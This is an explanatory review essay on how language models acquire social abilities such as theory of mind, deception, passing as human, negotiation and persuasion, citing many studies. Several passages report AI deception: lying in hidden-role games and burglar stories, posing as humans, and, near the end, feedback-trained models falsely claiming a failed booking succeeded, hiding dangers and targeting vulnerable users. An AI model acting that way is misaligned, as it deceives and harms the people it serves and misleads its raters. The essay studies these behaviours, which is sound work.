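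Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It did better than people on the original faux pas test, but follow-up tests suggested that this was only because it tended to assume that characters didn't know things.

More recent tests use longer chains of belief, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". Street, Siy and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on chains of six mental states (*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, 2026). This may come more from careful reading than from social insight, since people rarely need to follow six nested beliefs in conversation.

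### Do small changes break the results?

Soon after Kosinski published his first results, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. The character can then see the popcorn, whatever the label says. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 often passed the original version of such a test and failed the altered one. It may have been following a familiar script rather than tracking what the character could see. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a related objection to Kosinski's study, arguing that researchers should do more to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as they do with animals.

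Newer models are less easily misled by altered tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, so that models could not have seen them in training. Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it didn't. GPT-5 scored 9.5. These models had been trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This training is a form of practice, but it doesn't involve a social partner, so it doesn't count as an interactive trial.

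Most of the remaining errors came from two of the alterations. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong because anyone who pictures the room should realise that Adu can see where the flower is. Models may be worse than people at picturing a scene, but such questions are also harder than they look. The 757 people whom Strachan and colleagues tested on altered items also failed on half of the alterations.

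There is also some evidence that models internally separate a character's beliefs from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could read both from the activity inside two fairly small models while the models processed a false-belief story.

Almost all of these results come from post-trained models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what pretraining contributes. It covers 41 openly available models, including base models and versions trained to follow instructions. In each of 192 short passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The researchers checked which location the model assigned a higher probability as the ending of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the".

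The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing, and one of the best was a base model. Scores rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in model size, but instruction training made no significant difference. The average score was only 56.4%, and 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move.

This directly supports the weak reading of the argument about practice, because a base model has had no feedback from anyone. But the skill is narrow, and these models had not learned it as well as people have. The models were also fairly small, so the gap might close in larger ones.

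Even a perfect score on a test of reading other minds wouldn't show that a model can use what it has worked out. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model that correctly states what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly. For example, a chatbot might recognise that a customer is about to give up and still send another page of instructions.

### Deception on paper

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) adapts false-belief stories to test whether a model can create a false belief. In a typical story, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains something valuable, and the model has to choose an answer that protects the valuable item. In the harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to reason one step further. Guessing would score 50%.

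GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98% to 100% of the simple stories, while GPT-2 was at chance. GPT-4 scored 12% on one type of harder story and 62% on another. The 12% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that GPT-4 usually treated the hard story as if it were the simple one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the scores rose to 70% and 73%. Both models are more than three years old, and later improvement on altered false-belief tests suggests that current models would do better.

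*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the stories supply much of what the model needs to deceive. They state where the valuable object is, what the other character knows and what the model is supposed to want. The model only has to combine these facts, whereas a human liar has to guess what the other person knows and notice when they become suspicious. Nobody is actually deceived in the stories, either, so the deceptive quiz advice and the false identities on Reddit, which real people read, are better evidence in this respect.

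### Passing as human

The Turing test also uses real people. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. If judges pick the machine half the time, they can't tell the two apart.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two such experiments, one with psychology students and one with paid online participants. The conversations lasted up to five minutes. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), analyses 1,023 games from these experiments and adds an experiment with 396 games of 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

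| System | Instruction | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human almost three times as often as they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that it matched people's expectations of a human better than many humans did. The real people were not given a persona, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been.

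The two instructions make a large difference. Both told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The persona instruction also told it to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers chose this persona after trying five instructions and seven models. They didn't change any model's weights, but they used people's reactions to find out what worked, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when choosing an instruction for their persuaders. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human, but may be less able to work out how. People normally learn this from other people's reactions.

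A Finnish experiment suggests that newer models need less of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions from the description of the game that human players received, and added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model, and 3 were too unsure to count. The researchers had expected the model to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

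The sample is too small to show that Finns can't tell the difference at all. Correct verdicts led incorrect ones by 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from roughly −30 to +36. In their explanations, many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

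Passing as human for 15 minutes is a real social skill, and Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". But the judges didn't make it especially hard. Most made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, and they earned nothing extra for being right. In an earlier game described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot and recognised the bots 60% of the time. None of these experiments tested whether a model could keep up a false identity for days with someone who had a reason to check.

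### Games of hidden roles

In Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and everyone else tries to identify them and vote them out. The video game Among Us is similar, with impostors hidden among a crew that has tasks to complete. These games are harder than Hagendorff's one-step puzzles because players have to lie or detect lies over several rounds, in front of a group.

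*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents playing Among Us, cites earlier research which found that reasoning models are often very good at deceiving but worse at spotting deception. Researchers found a similar imbalance in Werewolf and other such games. This may be partly because a liar knows the truth and can choose a story, while the other players have to infer the truth from what several players say and do.

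But the two findings aren't independent when models play one another. If the other players are bad at catching liars, even a mediocre liar will win often. A model that fools five other models might not fool five people who have played together for years.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Werewolf Arena, a competition that rates models only against one another, so its best model could be better or worse than an ordinary human player. An earlier study put people and models in the same games and compared how often they won, but everyone had to speak in turn, which may have helped the models. In a normal game, people interrupt, answer accusations at once or attract suspicion by staying quiet. The evidence that untrained models can lie well in a group is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can pass as human in a private chat.

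### Bargaining

Negotiation is easier to score, because researchers can calculate what share of the available value the players obtained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a specialised program in a game where players traded coloured chips. The score was the players' combined gain as a share of the maximum possible.

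| Players | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| Specialised program using Bayesian statistics | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

GPT-4o and people did about equally well, though GPT-4o had no known training in this game. But the combined gain measures how well the group traded, not whether one player could get a better deal at another's expense. The specialised program's lead suggests that much of the difficulty is in calculation. A program following fixed rules also did better than language models in the simulated startup.

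Another weakness is that models take too long to agree when they negotiate with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached an agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, obtained 95.4% of the available value. But they took an average of about three rounds, when a theoretically ideal negotiation would have taken 1.25. Deals in this experiment lost value with every round. At a loss of 10% per round, for example, an agreement in round three is worth 81% of the same agreement in round one. The models lost between 21% and 34% of the available value to delay.

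How the value was divided depended mostly on how patient each model was told to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation. The company that made a model was also a more reliable predictor of which side gained than the model's general ability. The stronger model didn't win as consistently as we would expect if bargaining skill simply increased with general ability. The experiment included no human negotiators, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the models would get a good price from a professional buyer.

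### Diplomacy and Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, so they risk being betrayed.

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, translated the board into text and refined the format until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models played better. The results show that a model can follow the rules and negotiate at the same time, but the study compared models with one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against good human players.

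Meta's Cicero, which the company described in the journal *Science* in 2022, played against people. It combined a language model that wrote messages with a separate planner that chose moves. The language model had already learned from internet text, and Meta fine-tuned it on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner practised through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself.

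On each turn, Cicero predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far. The planner then chose a move for Cicero and a useful move for the other player to make. The language model wrote a message to fit this plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position. Cicero repeated these steps as new messages arrived.

Meta's earlier agent had learned only from self-play and did badly with partners that played like people. To avoid this, Meta kept Cicero's planner close to human play. In simplified form, if τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the move's estimated value, the planner chose the move with a probability proportional to

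τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ).

A large λ keeps the planner close to human habits, while a small one gives more weight to the value of the move. Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time and otherwise hold back, and attacking is worth one point more. The planner then attacks about 40% of the time with λ = 1 and about 97% of the time with λ = 0.2.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is stronger evidence than a contest between models, because human players had to decide whether to trust it.

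Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its success therefore doesn't show that it was better than people at conversation. It was better at choosing moves, which it had practised, than at talking, which it had learned by imitation. That fits the idea that practice matters, but Cicero's language model was also far smaller than today's, and a current model might negotiate better without any practice at Diplomacy.

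### What practice improved

A cleaner test is to train a language model on a social game and compare it with the same model before training. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a text game based on Among Us. The trained models played as crew members, who have to find the impostor. They learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely.

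Rewarding the model for good results in the game made it significantly better than the untrained version, and better than a larger untrained model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers then trained the model to listen, by having it predict the impostor's identity from the discussion, and to speak, by rewarding messages that helped other crew members identify the impostor. With this added training, the model won twice as often as it did with game rewards alone.

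Both versions had practised the game, so practice alone does not explain the doubling. Learning only from wins and losses was not enough to make full use of the conversations, probably because a win does little to show which message helped. Feedback on each message was much more useful.

General models already do well at passing as human and at simple deception, without known practice at either. They seem to be weaker at detecting deception and sharing evidence, where practice produced large gains. But detection may not require practice. The models in the Among Us experiment were small and started from a low level, so a frontier model might already play better than the trained ones did, and might gain less from the same training.

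The trained models also played with other models rather than people. Like the other models, they won less often when the researchers added tasks, because having more tasks to finish makes it harder for the crew to win that way. Their results still followed the expected trend in versions of the game they had not trained on, which suggests they had not just memorised one layout. But they may have learned habits that work only among similar players, as Meta's self-play agent did in Diplomacy.

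## How could predicting text teach an interactive skill?

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text, but much of that text shows people trying to influence one another, and some of it shows whether they succeeded. Novels describe lies and whether they worked. Published transcripts contain offers and counteroffers, and sales manuals explain what to say and why. Keeping track of what each party knows, wants and will accept can help a model predict the next line.

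### What the text records

The r/ChangeMyView archive is an unusually complete record of persuasion because posters award a delta to replies that change their view and have to explain how and why it changed. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 1.26 million posts and replies from the forum. Several people usually answer the same poster, so the archive includes successful and unsuccessful attempts to persuade the same person. A model that learns to predict these discussions is therefore trained on the attempt, the result and often the reason for it.

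To find out whether wording was related to success, the researchers paired each winning argument with a losing one that answered the same post in similar words. A simple statistical model could pick the winner of a new pair about 65% of the time by comparing the argument's vocabulary with the post's, and about 60% of the time from length alone. Winning arguments were usually longer and calmer, contained more links, and used more words that the poster hadn't. The researchers don't claim that any of these features made the arguments win.

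Predicting who would change their mind at all was harder. When people read two posts and guessed which poster had been persuadable, they did no better than chance. The best statistical model scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A modern language model can probably find subtler patterns, but only if the posts contain some sign of how open their authors are.

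### Inferring what people think

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argues that keeping track of who wrote a text helps a model predict it. One of his experiments used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing which type of author had written each article.

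Halfway through an article, the network's internal activity revealed the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that activity to the average for one type of author, 89% of the network's output matched that type's beliefs. So the network had learned to infer what type of author was writing, and this inference influenced what it wrote next.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an earlier network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it matched the star ratings 92% of the time, although the network was not trained on the ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

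A persuader also has to infer what someone believes from a few sentences, then write something that fits those beliefs. But learning to infer the highest price a negotiator would pay is much harder, because the negotiator may be trying to hide it, while a reviewer wants readers to know whether the trousers were any good.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human text could come to understand people better than they understand each other, because predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Anyone can pick two prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor the product. Similarly, a buyer in a negotiation knows her own limit, but a model that predicts her next offer has to work out that limit from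 what she has said, and it has to predict what the seller will say too.

The essay shows that pretraining can keep rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any model gets that far. Some commenters objected to its claim that the model's task is harder than being human, arguing that a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it. Even a model that predicts negotiators very well will write clumsy offers when it continues a clumsy negotiator's transcript, so its skill becomes useful only if something makes it write what a good negotiator would.

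### From predicting wins to winning

Imagine an archive of 1,000 replies to forum posts. In 200 of them, the writer gives evidence, and 30% of these replies win a delta. The other 800 contain only an opinion, and 5% of them win one. That makes 60 deltas for replies with evidence and 40 for replies without.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting which replies earn a delta. A model that hasn't learned that evidence helps would give every reply a 10% chance, and its average error on this prediction, measured as −log *p*, would be 0.33. A model that gives 30% to replies with evidence and 5% to the rest would have an average error of 0.28. Training therefore favours the second model, although the gain is small compared with the error on all the other words in the discussion.

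How often the model wins with its own replies depends on what it imitates.

| What the model writes | Share with evidence | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical replies | 20% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% | 10% |
| What successful replies look like | 60% | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% | 20% |
| Evidence every time | 100% | 1 × 30% | 30% |

A model that imitates only successful replies gives evidence 60% of the time, because 60 of the 100 winning replies did. It succeeds twice as often as a model that imitates all replies. But it also copies the 40 opinions that happened to win, even though opinions usually lose. To reach a 30% success rate, it would have to compare how often each kind of reply succeeds and always choose the better kind.

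Developers can get the 20% result without new practice, by showing the model only winning replies or by asking for a reply that would win. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this imitation as a cautious improvement on the original behaviour, provided the measure of success matches the real goal. The main weakness of this approach is that it changes behaviour too little when the choice of action has little effect on the result. For example, if replies with evidence won 11% of the time and replies with opinion won 9.75%, a model imitating the winners would give evidence 22% of the time, hardly more than the 20% in the archive.

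Imitating only the biggest successes can be worse than imitating everyone, because big successes may depend on luck. Suppose a calm explanation always moves a listener by 10 points. An insult moves one listener in ten by 50 points and pushes the other nine 10 points the wrong way, for an average of −4. A model that copied only the 50-point successes would insult everyone. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a simple gambling game to show that this kind of failure persists even with unlimited data.

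### When the winners had easier opponents

The calculation above assumes that evidence caused the wins. Suppose instead that the 200 replies with evidence all went to open-minded posters, who award a delta 30% of the time whatever anyone writes, and the 800 opinions all went to stubborn posters, who award one 5% of the time. The archive would look the same, but if each of the three models answered all 1,000 posters, each would win 10% of the time. The model that always gives evidence would have learned a habit that doesn't help, from people who won because they chose to reply to open-minded posters.

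This problem is called confounding. A hidden factor, here the poster's openness, affects both what people do and how it turns out. The forum reduces this problem because it contains rival replies to the same poster. If replies with evidence persuade the poster more often than others in the same discussion, the poster's openness can't be the reason. But timing might be, since Tan and colleagues found that the first two people to argue with a poster were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

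The way people choose opponents can also hide their skill. In the same archive, people who had tried to change at least 16 views did no better in later attempts than in earlier ones. They may have learned nothing from practice, or they may have improved and moved on to harder arguments. Tan and colleagues could not tell which, and a model trained on the same text would have the same difficulty.

Confounding can teach a model tactics that don't work, even in a ten-minute chat. The problem is probably worse for dealings that last months. Thousands of people have argued online about speed limits, but only a few companies ever bid to take over the same rival, and they bid because they thought they could succeed.

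### Learning to run tests by reading about them

Someone who only watches can have trouble telling what causes what. But they might learn how to run a test from other people's experiments, and then run one themselves when they get the chance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using networks that learned only from records.

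In one experiment, a network learned to imitate an expert working with five linked quantities, labelled A to E. The expert changed each quantity in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push a chosen quantity as high as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E. The researchers then gave the network new systems to control, in which E depended most strongly on D or on a quantity that acted through D. The network had learned how to find out which quantities matter, so it ran its own tests, found the new link and came close to the best possible score.

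The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. It read about objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features mattered in each task, and choosing an object that was unique in that feature earned a reward. The model could change an object and see whether choosing it earned the reward, then had to apply what it had learned to a final choice among new objects. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could still work out when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

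This is good evidence that a model can learn to investigate without practice, because Chinchilla had no post-training. But the tasks were far simpler than dealing with people. The model chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues also expect active training to produce more reliable strategies than learning from text alone.

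Writing about people often includes explanations of their behavior. Negotiation manuals explain why offers failed, and posters on r/ChangeMyView must explain what changed their minds when they award a delta. From such text, a model could learn to ask a resident what bothers them about a driving charge before arguing for it, without knowing beforehand whether the problem is the cost or the lack of buses. In a ten-minute chat, the resident can answer within seconds. A company that changes its pay policy may wait a year to see who leaves, and by then a new competitor nearby may also have influenced who left.

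### Doing better than the people in the data

Even if a model learns the right lessons from its text, it isn't obvious how it could exceed the people who wrote it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next move in written records of online games, without telling them the rules or showing them a board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The first two models both reached a rating of about 1500 playing against a chess program.

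They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. This works like a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the good move in some position 40% of the time, and their blunders are spread over many other moves. No single blunder is as common as the good move, so a model that always picks the most common move will play the good one. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances.

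The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed them, probably because their choices were less varied. Voting removes mistakes only when people make different ones. In the archive of 1,000 replies, the most common kind of reply is a bare opinion, so a model that always wrote that kind would win 5% of the time, half as often as the plain imitator. If it instead wrote the most common kind among successful replies, it would give evidence and win 30% of the time.

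A model can also exceed each of its sources by combining what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts who made different mistakes about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the most common answer among the experts was usually the right one. The paper also describes two other ways a model can exceed its sources. It can learn engineering from engineers and law from lawyers, because people tend to write about what they know, or it can join facts from both to answer a question that neither could.

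This could explain much of the persuasion results, where supplying relevant facts seemed to matter a lot. No debater has read what engineers, economists and historians have written about every proposal. But it doesn't show that a model would discover a way of handling people that nobody had written about. Zhang and colleagues say their result is about removing errors and isn't evidence of novel solutions.

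The chess models learned an interactive skill entirely from records, but only to the level of a decent amateur. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human. The gap is partly due to the chess models' small size, but it also suggests that practice can take a learner well beyond its examples when a game's results are clear and immediate.

### Errors that build up

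Records of skilled people mostly show the situations that skilled people get into. A learner that makes a mistake may end up somewhere the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if a learner errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, its expected number of errors over *T* steps can grow as fast as *T*²ε.

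Suppose a model writes a bad message 1% of the time, and after one bad message everything it writes is bad. Over 10 messages, it would write about 0.5 bad ones on average, compared with 0.1 if it always recovered at once. Over 20 messages, it would write about 2, nearly four times as many as over 10. Over 1,000 messages, it would write about 900, compared with 10 if it always recovered.

Later theoretical results are more encouraging. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators trained with the same kind of error measure as language models. They proved that losses can grow only in proportion to the number of steps if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can match the expert exactly. They also found that letting the learner act and consult the expert along the way doesn't improve on this without further assumptions.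 But people don't always act the same way, and when an expert's actions vary, losses can again grow with the square of the number of steps unless mistakes are easy to recover from. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learners that can't match their data exactly.

Experiments on language models show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

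In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models scored 39% lower on average when a user revealed a task bit by bit than when the user gave all of it at once. Models that went wrong rarely recovered. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to models misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability.

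A model's own earlier replies also contribute, because they can carry errors and invented facts forward, as Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed almost 3,000 conversations after replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing just one reply improved the result 64% of the time, provided the researchers picked the right one. The harm is therefore concentrated in a few replies.

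Compounding errors should matter little in a ten-minute chat, where a model writes perhaps seven messages and the other person can point out a misunderstanding. Over months, a model has many more chances to make mistakes, and it can't undo some of them. It can fix a wrong total by reasoning, but a supplier who has caught it lying may not accept a correction.

### Mistaking its own choice for evidence

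Another problem is that experts often act on information that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one of which holds a prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box. It also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

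When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize, when the chance is still 50%. The remedy is to treat an action of one's own as an intervention, which reveals nothing about facts one didn't know when choosing. In symbols, if θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the model's choice, the correct belief is

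P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ).

The same thing could happen in a negotiation. Suppose half of all buyers are desperate, and expert sellers, who know which ones, ask a high price from 90% of the desperate buyers and 10% of the others. A model that can't tell them apart happens to ask a high price. If it treats its own offer as an expert's, it raises its estimate that the buyer is desperate from 50% to 90%. The buyer then hesitates, as 30% of desperate buyers and 90% of the others would. The correct estimate falls from 50% to 25%, but the model's falls only to 75%, so it keeps asking a high price when it should lower it.

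*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies this to language models, which may treat having written a claim as evidence that it is true. How much this delusion matters depends on what else the model can observe. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) finds that the delusion is large when the expert's actions reveal a lot and the responses to them reveal little. In most of the persuasion experiments it should be a minor problem, because the persuadee has just typed out their reasons, but it could be serious in a long negotiation with someone who reveals nothing.

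Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that corrects the mistake, but it needs an expert who can respond to what the learner does, and a fixed collection of text can't provide one. Lampinen and colleagues offer a partial answer. A model that has learned to test its guesses can discover that the buyer isn't desperate, but only if it recognises that its first offer was a guess.

### What nobody wrote down

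Children learn what people mean partly from faces, voices and shared situations. Andreas points out that language models lack this social and perceptual context. This matters little in a text chat, where neither side can hear the other. It would matter more in a meeting, where a pause or a glance between two colleagues may be the only sign that an offer has gone too far.

Training text also has few direct records of private dealings, because people seldom publish transcripts of salary negotiations, takeover talks or the conversations that hold a coalition together. Many of the accounts that do exist come from participants who want to look good. Fiction fills some of the gap, but with scenes that an author found plausible.

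Failures are especially likely to go unrecorded. Suppose 100 managers threaten to resign unless they get their way, and 10 succeed. If 5 of those 10 describe it in a book or interview, but only 3 of the 90 who failed do, the threat will appear from the public record to work about 63% of the time, when it really works 10% of the time. Plenty of people have written about this bias, so a model could learn to discount boastful memoirs, but it would have to guess by how much.

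This is less of a problem for arguments with strangers, because forums preserve thousands of failed attempts next to the successful ones. But forums offer little guidance on sustained persuasion. Among 129 exchanges in which someone replied to the poster six or more times, Tan and colleagues found none that won a delta. A model that learned from these exchanges could predict that a long argument will fail, but it would have no successful example to copy. Histories and biographies describe people who persuaded others over months or years, but they may cover a year of conversations in a page.

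## How much of the skill came from feedback after pretraining?

Every commercial chatbot in the persuasion experiments had learned partly from people's ratings of its replies, which casts doubt on the premise that these models had no interactive trials. Even if no developer meant to teach them to persuade, they may have learned a good deal from the ratings about what people find clear, likeable or convincing.

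The best evidence comes from open models that received no such ratings. They were often less persuasive than models with more post-training, but they achieved most of the persuasive effect.

### Is a rating a trial of persuasion?

If raters prefer answers that agree with them, preference training teaches a model to flatter. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, which showed that language models tend to confirm their users' beliefs and gave some evidence that human feedback contributes to this. Flattery is a social skill of a sort, but it is poor preparation for persuasion, because a persuader has to disagree with people to change their views.

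Williams and colleagues also cite a result closer to persuasion. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could lead a model to mislead its raters into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. In such a case the model is persuading the rater, though about whether an answer is right rather than whether a policy is good.

Williams and colleagues took a well-behaved model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had it talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a worse rating when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should take the trip. In another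 setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users tried the harmful activity.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned it even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, and it targeted those users while treating the others properly. However, the researchers had written signs of gullibility into these users' descriptions, which made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be. The researchers had also designed the ratings to be exploitable. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence of what commercial chatbots have learned from approval than of what approval can teach a model.

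Ratings test persuasion more for some requests than for others. Someone who rates advice about quitting a job, for example, may be reacting to what the model has led them to believe, and a model trained on many such ratings has had some practice at influencing people.

### The largest experiment

Measuring what post-training adds requires models that differ in post-training and little else. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once; 42,357 different people took part.

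Participants rated a political position before and after a chat of two to ten turns, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group.

The researchers also had some people read a single 200-word message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points and its conversations moved them by 8.8, so interaction helped, unlike in the smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues. When the researchers asked again a month later, the effects had fallen to 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversations, so the benefit of interaction had almost disappeared.

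### Open models that had learned only to chat

Ten of the models are especially useful for judging what pretraining contributes. The researchers took base models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families and fine-tuned each on the same 100,000 example conversations from a public collection called UltraChat. The models learned to hold a conversation by imitating these examples. Nobody rated the models' replies, and the examples were not specifically about persuasion. The table gives these models' effects in the first experiment.

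| Model | Parameters | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 billion | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 billion | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 billion | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 billion | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 billion | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.0 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 8.7 |

Most of these estimates are uncertain by about a point in either direction. GPT-4o, which had OpenAI's full post-training, scored 8.4 in the same experiment. The researchers estimate that pretraining it took about as much computing as pretraining the largest Llama. So a model whose replies had never been rated was about as persuasive as a commercial chatbot of similar scale. This is probably the best evidence that a model can become persuasive without practice.

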